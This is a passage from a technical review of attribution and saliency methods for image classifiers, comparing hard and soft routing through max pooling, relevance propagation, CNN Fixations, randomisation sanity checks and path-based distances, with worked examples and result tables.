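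For some of the failures, there is a proof. Excitation backpropagation and one version of relevance propagation divide each unit's signal among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, and ignore negative ones. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices sends every starting signal in the same direction. Suppose every layer uses the matrix

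$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Layers passed | Signal that starts as (1, 0) | Signal that starts as (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The two starting signals could represent two different classes, but after three layers they give almost the same picture. The choice of class soon affects only the overall strength, and rescaling the picture for display removes that difference. In convolutional layers with small filters, the signals converge more slowly across the image, so the top layers can still change which regions are strong but have little influence on the detail within a region.

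This proof does not cover the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. Their filters keep negative weights, and the backward ReLU makes the calculation non-linear, so a fixed chain of non-negative matrices cannot describe it. For these two methods, Sixt and colleagues cite the image-recovery argument and measurements. They propagated pairs of random signals down from a high layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with each method and compared their directions. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and most of the other modified rules.

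The result also weakens the case for excitation backpropagation, which Mahendran had considered largely successful at making pictures depend on the chosen unit. Its contrastive version introduces negative values at the last layer, which makes the pictures more sensitive to the class. However, the layers below use the original rule, so the signals still converge there. Sixt and colleagues make the same criticism of Gu and colleagues' remedy, which subtracts a picture for all the other classes from the picture for the chosen one.

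Zheng and colleagues dispute part of this account. They argue that the upper layers may still influence the pictures even though randomising their weights leaves the pictures unchanged, because random weights still allow each layer to redraw its input. To test this, they set most of the upper layers' weights to zero instead, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in a fully connected layer. Much of the picture disappeared, so the pictures do depend on the upper layers' weights. However, such a drastic change provides little evidence about whether the pictures distinguish one class from another.

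### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the usual images make the test misleading. For example, a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network and a trained one could both correctly give a picture of the digit. The similarity would then be due to the task, not the method.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct picture differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image combined an object from a first group of classes, such as an espresso, with one from a second group, such as a baboon. The label depended only on the first object. After training, guided backpropagation and the gradient highlighted the espresso but not the baboon, whereas with a random network they highlighted both. In another task, images contained a digit and sometimes an added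 shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, and each network's pictures highlighted the object relevant to its task.

These examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, as the partly trained VGG-16 would suggest, but not that it responds to the chosen class. Each network learned to ignore the irrelevant object for every class it could predict, so its convolutional layers could filter that object out regardless of which class was chosen. A stricter test would train one network to recognise both the espresso and the baboon, then compare the pictures for the two classes. The human judges in the *Grad-CAM* study made almost this comparison, and with guided backpropagation they did no better than guessing.

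Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how the test measures change. Among other measures, Adebayo and colleagues had used the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures region by region and is high when their values rise and fall together. Two unrelated noise pictures have a similarity close to zero, so a method that produced fresh noise every time would get a near-perfect score. The gradient of a deep network is noisy, which may partly explain why it does well on the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomisation makes the network's function less smooth and so adds noise to the gradient.

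Their second objection is that a network with random upper layers has not changed completely. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so the grass should stay blank in both pictures. Large activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, those in the first group are at least ten times as large as those in the second, and the first group's total contribution to a unit above is positive. By the formula Binder and colleagues derive, the second group then has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the first. Some similarity between the two pictures is therefore correct, so the lowest similarity is not necessarily the best result.

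Zheng and colleagues doubt that large activations are the main reason. They projected only the largest 10% of a layer's activations in VGG16, and then only the smallest 10% of the non-zero ones. The pictures from the higher layers were practically the same.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with the effect of covering parts of the image. For 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions with blurred copies and measured how much the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, the gradient times the input and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than all three in the randomisation test. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a picture depends on the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

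The two results are compatible, because a method that highlights the main object regardless of class can do well on this test, as it can on the GrabCut test. The advantage also depends on how the test removes information. Sixt and colleagues cite a stricter version that retrains the network on the altered images, and there guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking.

Zheng and colleagues propose reading the pictures as the part of the input that the network uses, rather than as a score for each pixel. They tested this by giving a classifier its own guided backpropagation pictures in place of the original CIFAR-10 images. The evidence for the original decision stayed much the same for some images and changed a great deal for others. The network made more mistakes on the images where the evidence changed a great deal, so the pictures could be useful for spotting unreliable answers.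 The result is weaker evidence that the pictures isolate what the network used, because an exact copy of the image would also preserve every decision.

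## 2015 to 2026: crediting the winner alone or sharing within the window

Even when a switch correctly records where the maximum was, it can be a poor guide to how much the network depends on that value. Suppose a 2×2 window holds 0.50, 0.49, 0 and 0. Unpooling sends the whole signal to the position of the 0.50. But removing the 0.50 lowers the pooled value by only 0.01, because the 0.49 becomes the maximum. Removing the 0.49 alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers the pooled value by 0.50.

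There is more than one valid way to divide the credit, since either feature alone would give nearly the same maximum. One reasonable approach is to add the features to an empty window in both orders and average what each contributes. The 0.50 adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, for an average of 0.255. The same calculation gives the 0.49 an average of 0.245. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and here it splits the credit almost evenly.

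Soft routing is a cheaper way to share the signal. It gives position i of the window the fraction

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/\tau)},$$

where $z_i$ is the value at that position and τ, the temperature, sets how evenly the rule shares. At a temperature of 0.3, the four positions get about 0.43, 0.41, 0.08 and 0.08. A temperature near zero brings back hard routing, and a very high one gives every position a quarter. The near-tie now looks like a near-tie, though 16% of the signal goes to positions that contain nothing.

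### Following only the winners

Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *CNN Fixations*, took hard routing about as far as it can go. Their method traces a predicted label down to a set of single pixels, which they call fixations by analogy with the points where human eyes rest. It computes no gradient. It needs only the weights and the activations from one forward pass, and at each layer it produces a list of positions with no strengths attached:

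1. Start with the unit for the predicted class.
2. At a fully connected layer, multiply each lower activation by the weight that connects it to the chosen unit. Keep every lower unit whose product is positive.
3. At a convolution, multiply the patch of activations beneath the chosen unit by the filter weights, and add up the products separately for each feature map. Keep only the map with the largest total, and continue from the same position in that map.
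4. At a max pooling layer, move to the largest activation in the window.
5. Merge duplicates and carry on down to the pixels.

In the 4×4 example, the unit with weights 1, −1, 0.5 and 0.5 has the products 3, −2, 1 and 2. If its layer is fully connected, the method keeps the first, third and fourth features and traces them through the pooling layer to (2,2), (4,1) and (3,3). It counts all three equally, although the first contributed three times as much as the third, and discards the second, which lowered the activation.

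At a convolution, the trace could also move to the position with the largest product. Mopuri and colleagues found no significant difference between the two and kept the position fixed because this is faster. As a result, in VGG-16, where no convolution has a stride above 1, only the fully connected layers can add points and only the pooling layers can move them. From the top pooled map down, five switches determine which pixel of a 32×32 block gets the point, as in SegNet. Below that level, the filter weights matter only because they determine which feature map's switches the method uses.

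When two values nearly tie, a small change can therefore shift the result a good deal. If the 0.49 rose to 0.51, the dot would move by one pixel for a window in the first pooling layer and by about 16 pixels for one in the fifth. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, create the same problem because the trace follows only the larger of the two terms.

To test the method, Mopuri and colleagues discarded isolated fixations in each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using two settings tuned on separate images, and drew a box around the rest. A box counts as correct if the network's top prediction is the right label and the box overlaps the true one by at least half. The table gives the error rates. CAM, or class activation mapping, adds up the last layer's feature maps, weighted by their connections to the class. It works only in some architectures, so the table leaves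 out the two networks that had to be changed and retrained to use it.

| Network | CNN Fixations | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Contrastive excitation backpropagation | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 65.7% | 65.2% | 71.2% | 72.3% | – |
| VGG-16 | 55.2% | 61.1% | 56.5% | 64.2% | – |
| GoogLeNet | 57.5% | 61.3% | 74.3% | 69.3% | 60.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 54.3% | 58.0% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 48.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.7% | 67.5% | 75.3% | 65.0% | 55.4% |

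The errors look high partly because they include wrong labels, which account for about 40 points with AlexNet. CNN Fixations was the only method in the table to come first or second on every network. But CAM beat it by six points on ResNet-101 with a coarse map that uses no switches, so drawing a good box evidently doesn't require knowing exactly where each maximum was.

Finer tests gave mixed results. On a dataset of bicycles, cars and people scored pixel by pixel, CNN Fixations reached an average precision of 64.9%, against 60.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.9% for the gradient. But when Mopuri and colleagues used the boxes to find objects in a dataset the network had not been trained on, CNN Fixations and the plain gradient both had a recall of 0.32 and a precision of 0.36.

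They also altered two photographs very slightly so that VGG-16 gave the wrong label. They still found fixations on the original object and count this as robustness. This seems doubtful because, as in the "panda" experiment, the original object doesn't explain the new label. Their examples of ordinary mistakes are more encouraging. In photographs with several objects, the fixations marked the one the network predicted, such as a macaque or a loafer, rather than the one in the official label. But these are only a few hand-picked images, and the paper doesn't trace two different classes through the same image.

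### Relevance and reference values

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, keeps the strengths that CNN Fixations throws away. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) restates a common version, the αβ rule. Let $c_{ij}$ be the contribution of lower unit i to unit j, its activation times the weight. Leaving out constant terms, the relevance R of unit i (its share of the class score) is

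$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{[c_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k[c_{kj}]^+}-\beta\,\frac{[c_{ij}]^-}{\sum_k[c_{kj}]^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

Here $[c]^+$ is the size of c if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $[c]^-$ is the same for negative values. The rule shares out positive and negative contributions separately, and the condition on α and β keeps the total the same. With α = 1 and β = 0, it is identical to excitation backpropagation. In the 4×4 example, the activation of 4 divides as follows:

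| Position in X | Contribution | Relevance, α = 1, β = 0 | Relevance, α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| (1,3) | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| (4,1) | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| (3,3) | 2 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

Both columns add up to 4, and they disagree about whether the feature at (1,3) played any part.

The formula uses weights, and a pooling window has none, so pooling requires its own rule. The version in *Playing the Network Backward* sends all the relevance to the winner, so the runner-up in the near-tie gets none, just as with a gradient. The requirement that relevance add up doesn't determine which rule to use, because any division of the signal within the window satisfies it.

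DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the image with a reference, such as a blank image, and distributes the difference in the output. This also fixes only the total. If the reference window is empty, the pooled value has risen by 0.50, and giving the winner all of it satisfies the requirement as well as an even split does. If the reference window already contains the 0.49 and lacks only the 0.50, the pooled value rises from 0.49 to 0.50. Only the first position has changed, so it gets a credit of 0.01, which equals the effect of removing it. The winner's importance can therefore be determined once we specify what would have been there instead, and a switch doesn't record that.

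Attribution can start or end at a hidden layer instead of running all the way from the class score to the pixels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) describes attributing to and from particular hidden layers, after using example images to give the units there a meaning. A short stretch of network may contain one pooling layer or none, so the attribution depends on fewer choices about how to assign credit within a pooling window. It is also easier to check, because one can set a hidden feature to zero, run the rest of the network and compare the change with the attribution, without erasing anything from a photograph.

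### Softening only the backward pass

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) apply soft routing throughout a network. They start from the fact that, for a given image x, a network with ReLUs and max pooling acts as a single matrix W(x), apart from constant terms. The picture for class c is the row of W(x) that produces the score for c. They call this row the pullback, and in such a network it equals the gradient.

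They then change two backward rules and leave the forward pass alone. At a max pooling layer, they divide the signal by the formula above with a temperature of 0.3, and where windows overlap they add the shares. At a ReLU whose input was z, they multiply the signal by Φ(z/0.6), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

| Input to the ReLU | Ordinary gradient passes | Soft rule passes |
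|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 69% |
| −0.3 | 0% | 31% |
| −1.2 | 0% | 2% |

The method leaves the network's outputs unchanged, whereas replacing the ReLU or the maximum itself with a smooth function would change them. Unlike the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, it lets negative signals through, so features that count against a class still appear in the picture. The picture for the sum of two class scores is also still the sum of their separate pictures.

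The argument for softening is that hard choices are brittle. A feature may involve several units, some of which fall just below zero or come a close second in their window. The gradient omits these completely, and a tiny change to the image can bring one back and drop another. Satkiewicz and colleagues propose to show the average picture over slightly different images. Their soft rule for a ReLU is Φ(z/0.6), the probability that the ReLU is open if its input varies around z by a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.6. Similarly, the pooling formula gives the probability that each position would win if independent Gumbel noise were added to all four. At a temperature of 0.3, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.38, which is large for a window whose maximum is 0.50, so the empty positions get 8% each.

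The noise has a fixed size, so the split depends on the scale of the activations. For the window 2, 0, 0, 1 in the 4×4 example, the same temperature gives the 2 about 96% of the signal and the 1 about 3%, although removing the 2 would only halve the pooled value because the 1 would become the maximum. In a window with 0.05, 0.01, 0 and 0, every position gets roughly a quarter. Soft routing therefore helps when activations are close in absolute terms, but it doesn't generally measure the effect of removing one. Satkiewicz and colleagues use one pooling temperature for all layers and list temperatures that adapt to the layer or unit as future work.

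Softening also partly brings back a problem that the forward mask had removed. In the modified 4×4 example, it sends 0.375 to each position in the empty window, just as splitting ties equally did. If the ReLU's input there was −0.3, about 0.12 gets through at each position, so the picture contains a faint copy of a feature the image lacks. That may still be correct if one reads the picture as an average over slightly different images.

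### What the measures say

Satkiewicz and colleagues compared the soft rules with the gradient on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. These are the results for ResNet-50, a widely used network with skip connections:

| Measure | Better if | Gradient | Soft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | lower | 83.3 | 6.0 |
| Focus | higher | 0.634 | 0.746 |
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | 0.241 | 0.389 |
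| Maximum sensitivity | lower | 0.952 | 0.119 |
| Random-class correlation | near 0 | 0.032 | 0.062 |

**Infidelity** treats the picture e as a prediction. If someone subtracts a disturbance I from the image, the class score s should fall by the sum of the products of e and I. The measure is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathbb E_I\!\left[\big(\langle e,I\rangle-(s(x)-s(x-I))\big)^2\right].$$

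Each picture is first rescaled to its best overall strength, and the disturbances here then replace square patches with random values. After square roots are taken, the error in the predictions is about 9 points of class score for the gradient and about 2.4 for the soft rules.

**Focus** uses mosaics of several photographs and measures the share of the attribution that falls on photographs of the chosen class. These usually make up half of the mosaic, so a method that ignores the class should score about 0.5. Focus is therefore a better test of class sensitivity than the GrabCut test.

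**Faithfulness correlation** measures whether covering image patches with grey lowers the network's score more when those patches have more weight in the attribution map. **Maximum sensitivity** is the largest relative change in the map when the image changes slightly.

The last row of the table compares the picture for the true class with the picture for another class chosen at random. The two averages mean little, although the soft rules appear to do worse. Satkiewicz and colleagues average signed correlations, so an image with a correlation of 0.5 cancels one with −0.5. The figure is also unstable. A single step of their iterative method, described below, gives essentially the same picture, but the average was 0.006 instead of 0.062.

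The spread is more informative. The standard deviation of the correlations was 0.23 for the gradient and 0.42 for the soft rules (0.43 in the one-step run). So for a typical image, the pictures for two classes have more in common under the soft rules, either directly or with the sign reversed. A reversed sign may be legitimate, since evidence for a dog can be evidence against a car. But the correlations don't support the idea that softening makes pictures more specific to a class, and Focus supports it only indirectly.

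The explanation that softening approximates an average is less convincing than the scores. SmoothGrad, which does average over altered images, had an infidelity of 66.9, much closer to the gradient's than to that of the soft rules. If softening simply approximated such an average, SmoothGrad and the soft rules should have had more similar scores. However, SmoothGrad adds noise to the pixels, whereas the soft rules treat every unit's noise as independent. Satkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less plausible in networks with strong dependencies within a layer.

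Their PullbackAscent method applies the soft rules repeatedly. It adds the picture to the image, computes a new picture for the result, and shows the total change after five or ten steps. On ResNet-50, this lowered infidelity a little further, to 5.4, compared with 29.5 for the same procedure with gradients. With "ostrich" as the chosen class, necks, eyes and beaks appear in photographs that contain no ostrich, whereas the gradient mostly produces noise. The network has evidently learned recognisable ostrich features that the soft rules can bring out. But a beak added by the procedure did not activate the network in the original photograph, so these pictures don't serve the deconvnet's purpose of showing what in a photograph caused an activation.

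### How much of this is due to pooling

ResNet-50 has one max pooling layer, right after the first convolution, and 49 ReLUs, so one would expect most of the improvement to come from the ReLUs. Satkiewicz and colleagues didn't test soft pooling with ordinary ReLUs, which would settle this. They did vary the pooling temperature while keeping the ReLU temperature at 0.6, for ResNet-50 and for VGG11, which has five max pooling layers and 10 ReLUs.

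| Network | Backward rules | Infidelity | Focus | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.952 |
| | Soft ReLU, pooling at 0.01 | 5.8 | 0.714 | 0.332 |
| | Soft ReLU, pooling at 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.119 |
| | Soft ReLU, pooling at 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.748 | 0.114 |
| VGG11 | Gradient | 100.1 | 0.544 | 0.898 |
| | Soft ReLU, pooling at 0.01 | 9.1 | 0.596 | 0.555 |
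| | Soft ReLU, pooling at 0.3 | 16.3 | 0.614 | 0.212 |
| | Soft ReLU, pooling at 0.5 | 24.1 | 0.611 | 0.208 |

At a temperature of 0.01, pooling is nearly hard. The near-tie of 0.50 and 0.49 still splits 73 to 27, but a gap of 0.05 gives the winner over 99%.

None of the gain in infidelity comes from softer pooling. On ResNet-50 the pooling temperature hardly affects infidelity, and on VGG11 raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 made infidelity more than twice as bad. The ReLU temperature has a much larger effect. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3 on ResNet-50 raised infidelity from 6.0 to 25.5. On both networks, around 70% of the gain in Focus remained with nearly hard pooling.

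Soft pooling clearly improves stability. It cut maximum sensitivity by almost two thirds on each network, as one would expect if near-ties were flipping between slightly altered images. This helps anyone who wants the same picture from two nearly identical photographs. But the shared picture doesn't necessarily predict the network's behavior better, and the results on VGG11, the network with more pooling, suggest that it predicts it worse.

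Across the three networks tested, four ways of producing a picture and five measures, replacing the gradient improved 46 of 60 results and worsened seven, with seven unclear. The third network, a transformer, accounts for 20 of the 60. Its results are not evidence about pooling, because the method there changes how the signal passes through attention and normalisation.

### Comparing paths instead of pictures

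A picture adds up everything that reaches each pixel, by whatever route. *Playing the Network Backward* looks at the routes themselves by describing the backward pass as a game between two players, one on the side of the output and the other against it. A token starts at the chosen output unit and moves down the network:

- If the token is on a unit that was inactive, the player whose turn it is ends the game.
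- Otherwise the token moves to a random unit in the layer below, with a probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent.
- At a max pooling layer, the token always moves to the largest value in the window, or to the first of them if there is a tie.

The gradient at a pixel is the weighted number of arrivals on the first player's turn minus the weighted number on the second's, averaged over many such games. Each path's weight is multiplied at every unit by the sum of the absolute values of that unit's incoming weights. In the 4×4 example, the weights 1, −1, 0.5 and 0.5 have absolute values that sum to 3, so the token moves to the four pooled values with probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Multiplying these probabilities by 3 and negating the second gives the correct slopes, 1, −1, 0.5 and 0.5. The pooling rule then sends each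 slope to its switch position. A second version of the game uses contributions instead of weights and gives the αβ rule exactly.

Two networks, or two images, can now be compared by how likely each path is. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, the Hellinger distance is

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_{\text{paths}}\sqrt{P\,Q}}\,.$$

It is 0 if all the probabilities agree and 1 if the two have no path in common. The number of paths is enormous, but a single backward pass can compute the sum layer by layer.

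The paper repeated the top-down randomisation test with this distance. The distance rose sharply at the first randomised layer and stayed near the value for a completely random network. Some of the pictures changed much less. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, pictures from the αβ rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals when every layer was random. Across images, the distance between paths was almost unrelated to the similarity of pictures, with correlations no larger than 0.19.

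This is possible because very different paths can end at the same pixel. If one network reaches a pixel only through unit A and another only through unit B, they share no path, but their pictures may be identical. The paths thus contain the information about the trained weights, and summing them removes it. The pictures still fail, as the paper acknowledges, and a user who has only the picture is no better off.

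The early jump in the distance is also less of a discovery than it seems, because the paper proves that the overlap between two sets of paths can never increase from one layer to the next on the way down. Once random weights have changed the first move, the distance must stay at least that high in the layers below. The measure also ignores how much weight each path carries and counts only where the paths go.

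Hard pooling makes the distance very sensitive to near-ties. If a window's two values are 0.50 and 0.49 for one image and 0.49 and 0.50 for another, every path through the window goes to the first position for one image and the second for the other. Restricted to this window, the distance is 1, its maximum, although the two images are almost the same. With soft routing at a temperature of 0.3, it would be about 0.01. A large distance may therefore reflect many swapped near-ties rather than a different way of reaching the decision. Measuring how far the distances for randomised networks fall under soft pooling would show how much this matters, but the paper's game always uses hard max pooling.

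The paper does vary the temperature elsewhere, when the token chooses between the inputs of an ordinary layer. Sharper choices located objects better there. For ViT-B/16, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the share of the picture inside the object's outline from 0.461 to 0.723. This is compatible with the finding that softening ReLUs raised Focus, because the two temperatures have different effects. A soft ReLU readmits units that were just below zero, while a sharp choice between inputs concentrates the signal on the largest contributions. The version chosen for its localisation reached 0.711, against 0.644 for the best competing method, but its pictures were more than four times as sensitive to small changes in the image as those from the standard αβ rule, and relevance methods were better at ranking the pixels that mattered to the score.

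### Networks with little max pooling

The choice between hard and soft pooling matters less than it did when AlexNet and VGG16 were the standard networks. ResNet-50 shrinks its feature maps mainly with stride-2 convolutions, which have no winner, and vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 cut the image into patches and have no max pooling. Explanations also often stop before they reach a max pooling layer. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) find in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* that studies of a model's feature extractor mostly concern its top layers, and ResNet-50's only max pooling layer is near the bottom.

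A visualization traced back to the pixels still has to pass through that layer. The layer pools 64 feature maps in 3×3 windows to a size of 56×56, so it has 200,704 switches, which can hold at most about 636,000 bits, or roughly half as much as the 224×224 input image. Even a single early pooling layer could therefore supply much fine detail.

A transformer's attention weights are a counterpart to switches. An attention layer replaces the description of each patch with a weighted average over all patches, and it computes new weights for every image. Satkiewicz and colleagues and *Playing the Network Backward* both store these weights during the forward pass and send the signal back through them as if they were constant, much as a deconvnet does with switches.

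Unlike max pooling, attention mixes its inputs in the forward pass. If it gives four patches the weights 0.43, 0.41, 0.08 and 0.08, sharing the credit in those proportions describes how the patches were combined. A max pooling window passes on only the winner's value, so the shares exist only in the backward pass. But attention weights, like switches, depend on the input. Removing the first patch would change the weights of the other three, and a picture that holds the weights fixed can't show that change.
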